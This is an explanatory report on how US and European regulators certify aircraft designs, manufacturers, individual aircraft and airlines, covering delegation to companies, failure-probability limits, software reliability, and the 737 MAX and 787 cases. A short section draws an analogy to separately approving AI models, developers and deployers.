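# Aircraft, manufacturer and airline certification, delegation to companies, and what they offer AI oversight

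## The separate approvals that aviation requires

In aircraft certification, a government regulator decides whether a civil aircraft and the companies that build and fly it meet legal safety requirements. Before an airliner can carry paying passengers, the regulator must separately approve its design, the manufacturer's ability to build to that design, the individual aircraft, and the airline. Regulators let approved companies do much of the checking on their behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

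In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with the member states' aviation authorities. EASA's *Subject matter and objectives* (2018), the opening article of the EU's basic aviation regulation, establishes the agency as an independent body and provides for it and the national authorities to apply the same rules, each in its own area. Broadly, EASA handles designs, and the national authorities handle individual aircraft and most airlines. The guide *Certification by EASA* quotes the basis for this split, Article 77, under which the agency acts for the member states as "state of design, manufacture or registry" in design certification.

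Those terms come from how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides duties among countries according to their relation to the aircraft. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* is organized the same way. The state of design oversees the organization responsible for the design and for its continued safety in service. The state of manufacture oversees the organization responsible for production. The state of registry, where the aircraft is registered, oversees that particular aircraft. The state of the operator, where the airline has its main place of business, oversees the airline.

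For a US-built aircraft in a US airline's fleet, all four responsibilities fall to the same country, but they are often split between countries. A Brazilian company might design and build an airliner that an Irish leasing firm owns and registers in Ireland, and that a Kenyan airline flies. Brazil's regulator is then responsible for the design and the factory, Ireland's for the individual aircraft, and Kenya's for the airline. The FAA's *Introduction to the Model Civil Aviation Safety Act*, which accompanies template regulations for other countries, treats such mixtures as normal in most states.

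This division of responsibilities can fail when aircraft are leased. A registry state may be able to monitor little of what happens to an aircraft that operates entirely on another continent. ICAO's *Operation of Aircraft* (2010) acknowledges that the state may then be unable to meet its responsibilities, particularly if the aircraft is leased without a crew. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, allows the registry state to transfer some of its duties to the operator's state by agreement.

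### One airliner, from drawing board to passenger service

Suppose a US manufacturer designs and builds a new airliner and sells it to a US airline. Most of the rules that apply are in the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps current online as the eCFR. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* covers the design, the factory and the individual aircraft, and its *Certification* covers the airline.

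The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The application needs only a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever basic data the company has so far. For an airliner, it stays open for five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. Within that time, the company must produce evidence that the design meets every applicable requirement, and the FAA must find the evidence sufficient. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the aircraft's strength, and the limits within which crews may operate it, but it does not authorize anyone to carry passengers.

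To build the aircraft in series, the company needs a production certificate. It can apply only if it holds the type certificate, holds a supplemental type certificate (which approves a modification to an existing design), or has a licence to use either. FAA's *Production Certificates* describes the approval as permission to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. Before granting it, the FAA audits the company's organization, facilities and quality system (the written procedures for making sure that what it builds matches the drawings).

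Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the registered owner applies for. The certificate states that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

The airline must also have its own approval. US law calls this an air carrier certificate, but this report uses the general term "operator certificate". The statutory test, as FAA's *Introduction to Certification* quotes it, is whether the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". With the certificate, the airline receives operations specifications, which list the kinds of flying it may do, the regions where it may do it and the procedures for each class and size of aircraft. The airline must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. Finally,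 it needs a separate economic licence from the Department of Transportation.

| Approval | Who holds it | What it covers | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The company that obtained approval of the design, or one that later acquired the certificate | The design, including materials, processes and operating limits | The holder surrenders it, or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date |
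| Production certificate | A manufacturer with rights to the approved design | The manufacturer's quality system and the listed models it may build | The holder surrenders it, or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date |
| Airworthiness certificate | The owner of the aircraft | One aircraft: its match with the approved design and its condition | The aircraft leaves the US register, required maintenance lapses, or the FAA suspends or revokes the certificate |
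| Operator certificate | The airline | The airline's ability to operate safely, within its operations specifications | The airline surrenders it, or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise terminates it |

None of the four approvals normally has a fixed expiry date, so the FAA's main control over certificate holders is its power to reinspect. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*, the agency may reinspect an aircraft or a production certificate holder at any time, and may amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if safety and the public interest require it. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that also investigates accidents. According to NTSB's *How to file an Appeal*, the holder has 20 days to appeal in a routine case, and a timely appeal postpones the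 order until the judge or the Board decides. Emergency orders follow a different procedure.

Under eCFR's *Duration and surrender of certificate and operations specifications*, the FAA can suspend an airline's authority for one kind of operation without suspending its whole certificate, so the airline can continue its other operations.

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* also lists certificates for pilots and other aviation personnel, airports, air navigation facilities and "air agencies", a category that includes repair stations and flying schools.

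Europe adds an approval that the American sequence lacks. In the United States, "any interested person" may apply for a type certificate, and approval depends on the design. EASA also approves the design organization, and according to the preamble to an EU regulation, approved design and production organizations must maintain a management system. Congress once moved in the same direction. Under the 2019 U.S. Code, the FAA could certify a design or production organization and then rely on that organization's own statements that its products complied. Congress has since replaced that provision with one that requires companies seeking or holding an airliner's type certificate to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command work and how they can fail.

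### Why the approvals are separate

An aircraft with a sound design can still be badly built, flown or maintained. A design error is present in every aircraft of the type, however carefully each one is built. A manufacturing error can occur even when the design is correct, and may affect only one aircraft or batch. Poor training or skipped maintenance at an airline endangers that airline's passengers and may have nothing to do with the manufacturer.

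The reporting rules reflect the same divisions. A type certificate holder must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect in one of its products has caused any of a list of serious events, including fires, engine failures and the loss of more than one hydraulic system. It need not report failures that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. If an accident investigation shows that a product is unsafe because of a defect in its manufacture or design data, the FAA can require the manufacturer to report what it found and how it proposes to correct the problem.

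Separate approvals also let the regulator match the remedy to the fault. If a design is unsafe, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that applies to every aircraft of that type. If asked, the type certificate holder must submit a corrected design and make the details available to every operator. When the problem is a single aircraft or airline, the FAA can suspend that aircraft's airworthiness certificate or that airline's operator certificate. A manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft that does not match its approved design faces a fine of up to $1 million per aircraft.

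Whether a certificate can be transferred depends on what the regulator examined. A company may sell or license a type certificate after notifying the FAA, because the design stays the same whoever owns it. An airworthiness certificate passes to the buyer with the aircraft. A production certificate cannot be transferred, because the FAA granted it after auditing one company's people, procedures and premises, and a buyer might have none of these.

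Once the FAA has approved a factory's quality system, new aircraft from that factory qualify for airworthiness certificates "without further showing", although the agency may still inspect them. A manufacturer without a production certificate can normally build for only six months after the design approval, and during that time the FAA inspects each aircraft itself. The agency warns that its limited resources may cause delays. Approving the company replaces much of the inspection of its aircraft, which is efficient as long as the company's procedures work as its manual describes.

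Separate approvals can leave one company without information it needs from another. *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, a commentary by the training firm Sofema Online, notes that production defects can escape notice if the people responsible for the design never hear of them. US rules try to prevent such problems by requiring companies to share information. A manufacturer's quality system must include a way to help the design's owner deal with failures in service, and the design's owner must supply maintenance instructions with the aircraft and make later changes to them available.

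### From the Air Commerce Act to the Federal Aviation Act

The scheme took about three decades to reach roughly its present form in the United States. The first step was the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926 at the urging of aviation leaders, who believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action (FAA, 2012). The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, issuing airworthiness certificates and investigating accidents. On December 31, a new Aeronautics Branch in the Commerce Department, led by the lawyer and former Army flier William P. MacCracken, issued its first regulations, which required aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce to have a licence and an identification number.

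Design approval followed within months, when the Branch issued the first type certificate on March 29, 1927. It went to the Buhl Airster, which FAA's *The Foundation* describes as a three-place open biplane. A month earlier, the Branch had named 57 physicians as aviation medical examiners. They were the first "designees", private individuals who carry out official examinations for the regulator, so delegation is slightly older than the American type certificate.

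In 1938 Congress moved civil aviation out of the Commerce Department to an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority. For a time, the authority regulated both safety and the airline business, including a new power over fares, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The commission credits a series of midair collisions and the coming of jet airliners with spurring the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it the job of writing safety rules. The agency became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967.

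Section 603 of the 1958 Act covered type, production and airworthiness certificates in separate, successive subsections, and section 604 covered airlines. According to the historical notes in the U.S. Code, today's provisions derive from these sections, and the power to delegate derives from section 314 of the same Act. Congress reworded and renumbered the law in 1994 and has amended it several times since, but the main things that need approval are still those named in the 1958 Act.

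### Delegation, and the question for AI

Under delegation, a regulator authorizes a private person or company to examine, test or certify on its behalf and supervises the work. This differs from self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and judges its own compliance, because the regulator sets the requirements, can overturn the delegate's decisions and can revoke the delegation.

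Under US law, the FAA's Administrator may rescind a delegation at any time and for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate. The Administrator may also reconsider a delegate's action without waiting for a complaint, and must change or reverse the action on finding it unreasonable or unwarranted. The FAA therefore keeps its legal authority, but how much delegation differs from self-regulation in practice depends on how closely the agency supervises. Supervision becomes harder when the delegate is a large manufacturer whose own employees make official findings about its aircraft, as happens under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

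Artificial intelligence involves comparable objects and companies. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs such as answers, predictions or actions. Its behavior depends on a large set of numerical values fixed by training on data. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organization that uses the model or a product built on it, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot or a hospital that uses AI to summarize patient records. The same company can be both developer and deployer.

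A regulator could in principle approve the model, the developer and the deployer separately, much as the FAA approves a design, a manufacturer and an airline. It could also let qualified people inside or outside those companies do part of the checking. Whether this is a good idea depends a good deal on whether an inspector can distinguish a defect present in every copy of a model from one that a particular deployer introduced, as is possible with faults in aviation, and so know which company has to fix it.

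## How an aircraft design is approved

A company that applies for a type certificate must show that its design meets a fixed list of requirements, called the certification basis. The list normally consists of the airworthiness standards in force on the day of the application. For an airliner, these are mainly in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The date matters because the FAA amends its standards during the years it takes to develop an airliner.

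A company cannot use old standards indefinitely. Under the procedures in the eCFR, if an application to certify an airliner design expires before the FAA issues the certificate, the company must apply again or extend the application. If it extends, the design must meet the requirements in effect on a later date, which can be no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. The company may also choose to meet a newer amendment, but it must then meet any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

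When existing standards don't suit a novel or unusual feature, the FAA writes special conditions. These are extra requirements for that product alone, meant to give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that updated the standards for aircraft systems, notes that the agency had been handling new flight control technology through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. A finding of equivalent safety lets the FAA approve a design that doesn't literally meet a requirement if other features make up for the difference.

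For each requirement, the company needs a means of compliance, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or a comparison with a similar system already in service. The FAA publishes advisory circulars that describe methods it will accept. One of them, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers the safety of aircraft systems. Companies may propose other methods. The FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not satisfy the rule. It advises companies to get its agreement on their methods early.

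The company then carries out the analyses and tests. Before it presents an aircraft or part to the FAA for testing, it must show that the materials, parts and assembly match the drawings. It may not then alter the item without permission, because the results might otherwise apply to a different design from the one in the drawings. The company's test pilot flies the aircraft first and signs a report of the results.

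After that, the company conducts every flight test the FAA finds necessary. These include at least 150 hours of flying to check that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft. Testing must stop if the company's pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight.

The company submits this evidence, called its showing of compliance, with a signed statement that it has met the requirements. The FAA, or company staff acting on its behalf, then makes the findings of compliance. The FAA must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, even if no specific rule covers that feature. An applicant that passes is legally entitled to the certificate.

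### Failure severity and probability

Many requirements cover things a company can measure directly, such as whether a wing carries a given load. The rule for aircraft systems, section 25.1309, instead limits how likely a failure may be, with stricter limits for failures that would do more harm. It states these limits in words, and the FAA supplies numbers for companies that calculate probabilities.

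| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
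| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and must prevent that failure from being catastrophic, even if they calculate that it is very unlikely. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the company can show that they are independent. For example, the loss of two hydraulic lines that run side by side past the same wheel might count as a single failure, because a burst tire could cut both.

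To apply the limits, engineers list what each system does and work out what would happen if it stopped working or operated at the wrong time. They then trace the possible causes. A fault tree starts from the dangerous outcome and identifies the combinations of failures that could produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis starts from the individual parts and traces the effects of their failures on the larger system.

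Suppose an aircraft would crash only if two independent electrical channels both failed during a one-hour flight, and each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can measure each channel's failure rate in service, but nobody has observed the combined rate. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, so companies separately study causes that could make both fail, such as equipment installed too close together.

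The calculation is also wrong if a backup has already failed without anyone noticing. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe. Since September 26, 2024, the rule has required companies to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to minimize how long they can last. If two failures could together be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, two further limits apply. Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The one-in-a-billion limit still applies to the whole combination.

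Pilots are harder to include in the analysis because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors. A company must check that pilots will recognize a failure and have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. Its analysis may then assume that they do respond correctly. The failure's severity class can therefore depend on a judgment about how pilots will behave, as it did in Boeing's hazard ratings for MCAS, the flight control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

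The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million hours. Analyzing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each less than once in a billion hours.

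The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. If 1,000 airliners each flew 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours, one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.06 accidents on average, and 100 such conditions would cause six. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

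Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour, a company would need a test time T of about 3 billion hours. That is some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, or about a million years at 3,000 hours a year. Any failure during the test would make the required time longer. The FAA requires 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft with a new type of engine. Even without a failure, those hours would show only that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100 per hour, which is 10 million times too high.

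For hardware, engineers can partly avoid the problem by measuring the failure rates of components and multiplying them, as in the example of the two electrical channels. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start, but it still fails unpredictably because nobody knows when it will receive the inputs that expose a fault.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli examined several ways around the testing problem. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, which is 10 times as strict per hour as the FAA's figure. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

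One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the six stages recorded. If that trend continued far beyond the range of the data, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these alone would take an average of about 340,000 years.

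Faster testing helps with only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the required testing takes little more than a year. A flight control computer handles 10 or more inputs a second, so there is much less idle time to skip. Testers must also check whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing the answer.

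Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers working from the same specification may make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

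The programs in that experiment failed fairly often, so the experiment cannot show how often extremely reliable programs fail together. Measuring that would again take too much testing. In Butler and Finelli's example, programs fail simultaneously once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably reveal no such failures.

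Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that reliability requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They thought the difficulty was more often in demonstrating such reliability than in achieving it. A simple Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior opinion using evidence, supports this. Someone who starts with no firm view of the failure rate and sees T hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance of another T hours without one. A billion-hour guarantee therefore needs either a comparable amount of failure-free operation or strong reasons from outside the test.

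### What development assurance establishes

For complex systems, the FAA accepts a different kind of evidence, called development assurance. The company follows a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation, and the process is stricter when the consequences of failure are more serious. The FAA explains that testing these systems exhaustively may be impossible because engineers cannot identify every state they might enter, or impractical because there would be too many tests.

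The main standard for software is DO-178C, published by the industry standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, the company must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. It must also account for code that serves no requirement and have much of the checking done by people who did not do the original work.

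Level A also requires a demanding check on the tests themselves. Suppose a program should deploy a braking device only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has closed the throttle. The tests must include cases showing that each condition can change the result on its own. The check helps reveal logic errors and untested code, but it does not test every possible sequence of inputs.

A company that follows DO-178C can show that it has checked its software thoroughly against the written requirements, but this does not give it a failure rate. Level A does not mean one failure in a billion hours. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which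 confidence can be placed". An analyst can calculate the probability that a computer's hardware will fail, but has no comparable number for a mistake in its program.

A second limitation is that software can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Another standard, ARP 4754, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checking that the requirements are complete and correct. That check depends on engineers foreseeing how the systems, the pilots and the surroundings will interact. If they overlook a situation, the software team may build the same omission into the software.

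Butler and Finelli warned that, without a major change in methods, the spread of software that nobody could validate statistically made major disasters "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". In airline flying, the rate of fatal accidents instead fell over the following decades, even as software took over more functions. Their mathematics remains sound, but the inability to demonstrate a very low failure rate in advance did not mean that engineers were failing to achieve one.

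### Confidence from service experience

The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this success in his book *Rational Accidents*. He accepts that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability that regulators demand of airliners, and argues that confidence comes from stable designs and long service records. Manufacturers change their aircraft slowly, so a new type has much in common with older ones that have flown many millions of hours. Investigators find the causes of accidents, engineers correct them, and later designs keep the corrections. Downer contrasts this with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to provide a comparable record.

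The 3/T calculation supports part of this argument. If a type flies 30 million hours without a catastrophic system failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is one per 10 million hours, the limit British regulators originally set for all of them together. A large fleet can fly 30 million hours in a few years, so service experience can support the original goal for the aircraft as a whole. Confirming the limit of one per billion hours for each separate failure would still take 3 billion hours without that failure.

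A new type has no such record. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in the first year without a catastrophic failure, their record supports only the conclusion that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is the limit for a major failure. The first passengers rely on the engineers' analysis and on the new aircraft's similarity to its predecessors.

The FAA has kept the probabilities from the Concorde program because aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe principles and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience shows that the failure can occur.

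The Boeing 787 shows what can go wrong without that experience. It used large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners of its size. Deborah Hersman, then head of the NTSB, said in February 2013 that Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries had done so within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more smoking batteries in that many flight hours would have been about 1 in 20,000. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA give its engineers better guidance and training on checking the assumptions and data behind safety assessments of new technology.

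Other cases fit Downer's argument less well. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, used digital computers to pass the pilots' commands to most of the control surfaces. This was a large change for an airliner, yet the A320 went on to have a good safety record. Downer's supporters could reply that Airbus kept some mechanical backups and could draw on Concorde's earlier electronic controls. But analysis and careful development probably contributed too, since a service record cannot explain why the first aircraft of a new kind are usually safe.

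A long record can also create false confidence. The 737 had been flying for about half a century when the MAX entered service, but that experience was not evidence that a function Boeing had just added was safe. A long record is evidence of safety only for the parts of a design that have stayed the same, and only if their surroundings and use have not changed in ways that affect safety.

### Changes to an approved design

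Under US rules, a manufacturer that changes an existing design needs a new type certificate only if the FAA finds the change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation. Otherwise, the manufacturer can seek approval for the change under the existing certificate. Manufacturers produce derivatives this way, such as versions of an airliner with new engines.

The changed product rule, section 21.101, determines which standards apply. In principle, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies to make the change, but the exceptions are broad. The company may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. Even when a change is significant, older standards can apply to areas it does not affect, and to affected areas where meeting the new standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially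 to safety.

A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must also consider each change in the context of relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder for a company to avoid newer standards by dividing a large redesign into small steps.

A derivative may therefore have a certification basis that combines standards from different decades. A new navigation system might have to meet the latest requirements, while an unchanged door need only meet those in force when the type was first approved. The older standard cannot predate the one in the original certificate. The FAA can still impose special conditions on novel features, and certain later safety improvements apply to airliners regardless of these exceptions.

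This arrangement has a reasonable safety case. Redesigning a system that has worked for millions of hours can introduce new faults, and the money spent on the redesign might do more good elsewhere. Downer's argument also supports the arrangement, because past experience remains more useful when changes are small. The rule also spares manufacturers the cost of recertifying a whole aircraft for every improvement.

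The main objection is that a newly built aircraft may contain features that the FAA would not accept in a new design. Manufacturers also have a financial reason to keep a change from counting as significant. A change may have wider effects than it first appears to, particularly when software connects systems that used to be separate. For any modification, the FAA expects the company at least to check how it affects the existing safety assessment. The result can range from a short statement that the old work still applies to a plan for new analysis and tests. If the company misjudges the effect at this stage, engineers may never examine the problem.

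### Correcting a design after approval

A design can meet every requirement in its certification basis and still turn out to be unsafe. The FAA then issues an airworthiness directive, which can require inspections, replacement parts, changes to the flight manual or new operating limits. To issue one, the agency must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, but it does not have to show that the manufacturer broke a rule.

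A directive's deadline depends on how dangerous the defect is. Some directives give airlines months or years to do the work during scheduled maintenance. Others take effect before the next flight and ground the type until the manufacturer has a solution. The FAA grounded the 787 this way on January 16, 2013, after the second battery incident. Flights resumed that spring after the FAA approved a redesign that added insulation around the battery cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft.

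The FAA can also require a review of many older types at once. In 1996, a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747. In 2001, the agency ordered manufacturers to reexamine the fuel tanks of larger turbine-powered airliners it had approved since 1958, including many that had met the standards of their time. The companies generally had until December 6, 2002 to complete the reviews, design any changes needed to meet the specified fuel tank safety requirements, and write maintenance instructions to keep ignition sources out of the tanks.

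## How the manufacturer, each aircraft and the airline are approved

To obtain a production certificate, a manufacturer needs a quality system that meets section 21.137 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015) explains the system's 15 elements, which include control of drawings, manufacturing processes, inspections, measuring tools, suppliers and defective parts. The company must also name an accountable manager, who has authority over all production under the certificate and is the FAA's main contact.

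Factory workers may use only current, approved drawings and instructions. The manufacturer should be able to trace materials from raw stock to the finished aircraft, and it must keep inspection records for at least five years, or 10 for critical components. It must test-fly every aircraft it builds, unless it exports the aircraft unassembled. If workers adjust something after it has passed a test, in a way that could affect the result, they should repeat the test.

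### Suppliers and defective parts

An airliner contains parts from hundreds of companies, many of which buy from suppliers of their own. The FAA does not approve these suppliers. The manufacturer, as holder of the production certificate, must make sure that everything they supply meets its requirements, at every level of the supply chain, and cannot transfer that responsibility by contract. FAA inspectors may visit a supplier, but the manufacturer cannot count those visits as part of its own supplier control. The manufacturer must also have a process for suppliers to report defective parts that they have already shipped.

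If an inspector finds a bracket with a hole drilled slightly out of place, the company must label the bracket and keep it away from good parts. Authorized staff, who usually sit as a material review board, then decide whether to scrap it, send it for rework or accept it as it is. Accepting it changes the design of that one aircraft, and a major change needs design approval from the FAA. If they scrap the bracket, the company must make it unusable so that nobody can install it later.

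The company must also look for the cause, and senior managers should review records of defective parts for trends. If a bad part leaves the factory, which the industry calls a "quality escape", the manufacturer must correct the problem and should also fix the weakness in its quality system that let the part through.

This system depends on records of the work. If a mechanic reopens finished work and doesn't record it, inspectors have no reason to check that it was closed up properly. In 2023, a 737 MAX left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held a door plug in place, after workers removed the plug and didn't record it.

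### FAA audits of manufacturers

Under *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026), an order to its inspectors, the FAA audits a manufacturer at intervals that depend on risk. The inspector assigned to the company carries out some audits, and others focus on how the company controls its suppliers. Less often, the FAA audits the whole quality system. Every audit must examine products as well as procedures.

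Each year, the FAA rates how much harm a manufacturer's mistakes could do and how likely the company is to make them. The top category for potential harm is mainly for companies that build more than 100 aircraft, 500 engines or 1,500 propellers a year, have at least two models in production and rely heavily on outside suppliers. If the FAA also considers such a company likely to produce defective work, the agency must carry out at least 18 audits a year at manufacturing sites and a full quality system audit at least every two years. The FAA may audit a low-risk maker of noncritical parts once in three years.

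Inspectors should reassess a company when its circumstances change, for example if key staff leave, production moves to another site or a labor dispute seems likely. Under a May 2026 revision, inspectors should also compare findings from several past audits, because lapses that look isolated may have a common cause.

Boeing completes several hundred airliners a year, so even 18 audits cover only a small sample of its work. An audit can show that a procedure exists and that employees followed it in the cases the inspector examined. It is much less likely to catch an occasional lapse, particularly one that left no paperwork.

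### What ties one aircraft to its design

To be airworthy, an aircraft must both match its approved design and be in safe condition. A new aircraft that matches every drawing but has a flat tire is not airworthy, nor is one in excellent mechanical condition that contains an unapproved part.

The manufacturer's records link each aircraft, by serial number, to the approved design. Aircraft of the same model rarely stay identical, because their owners choose different equipment and later repair or modify them. Each aircraft's record therefore has to include approved modifications and repairs, and any work the FAA has ordered. Gaps in these records can be expensive for an airline buying a used aircraft, even if nothing is physically wrong, because it may have to inspect or replace parts whose history it can't establish.

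The airworthiness certificate must be on display in the aircraft, but it does not mean that the aircraft is fit to fly on a given day. The airline and the captain have to decide that before each flight, using the maintenance records and their own inspection.

Airliners often fly legally with something broken. For each airline, the FAA approves a minimum equipment list of what may be out of service, for how long and with what precautions. For instance, an aircraft with one faulty air conditioning unit might be allowed to carry passengers if it flies at a lower altitude. Each airline's list must be at least as strict as the master list the FAA publishes for that aircraft type.

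### The airline's certificate

Part 119 of the regulations determines which companies need an operator certificate and which operating rules apply to them. Part 121 covers airlines that fly scheduled services with larger aircraft, and Part 135 generally covers smaller commuter and charter operators.

An applicant goes through five phases:

1. **Preapplication.** The company tells the FAA what it intends to fly and where. The FAA appoints a team and checks that the company understands what it is taking on.
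2. **Formal application.** The company submits its manuals, training programs, schedule and evidence of its managers' qualifications. A Part 121 airline normally needs a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector.
3. **Design assessment.** Inspectors compare the company's written procedures with the regulations. "Design" here refers to the airline's procedures, not to its aircraft.
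4. **Performance assessment.** Inspectors watch the company's staff use the procedures.
5. **Administrative functions.** The FAA issues the certificate and operations specifications, and plans how it will supervise the new airline.

The fourth phase includes practical demonstrations. In one, flight attendants must open half of the floor-level exits they are responsible for and have the slides ready within 15 seconds. The airline must also make proving flights without paying passengers, normally for at least 50 hours for each aircraft type and kind of operation. A type new to commercial service needs at least 100 hours, although the FAA can reduce that figure. FAA inspectors ride along and present the crew and ground staff with problems such as a closed airport or a mechanical fault.

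These flights can show the FAA whether the dispatchers, mechanics and crews can run a flight together, which it could not learn from the manuals. There are too few flights to reveal rare causes of accidents.

The operations specifications list each of the airline's aircraft and specify whether the airline may, for example, land in very low visibility or fly a twin-engine aircraft far from the nearest suitable airport. An airline that goes beyond them breaks the law, even if it has a valid certificate and the aircraft is airworthy. The FAA can amend them on its own initiative, but it must normally give the airline at least seven days to comment and 30 days' notice before the change takes effect. In an emergency, it can amend them immediately.

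#### Maintenance and continuing surveillance

The airline is primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft, even if it pays another company to maintain them. For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the first airlines to buy it propose a schedule of inspections and other maintenance, which an FAA board reviews. Each airline builds its own maintenance program from that schedule and adjusts it with experience.

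Some maintenance tasks come from the safety analysis used to approve the design. For example, a backup valve could fail without anyone noticing, and the manufacturer may have calculated that this risk is acceptable only if somebody tests the valve every 1,000 flight hours. The test then becomes mandatory. If an airline skips it, the original calculation is no longer correct, even though the aircraft's design has not changed.

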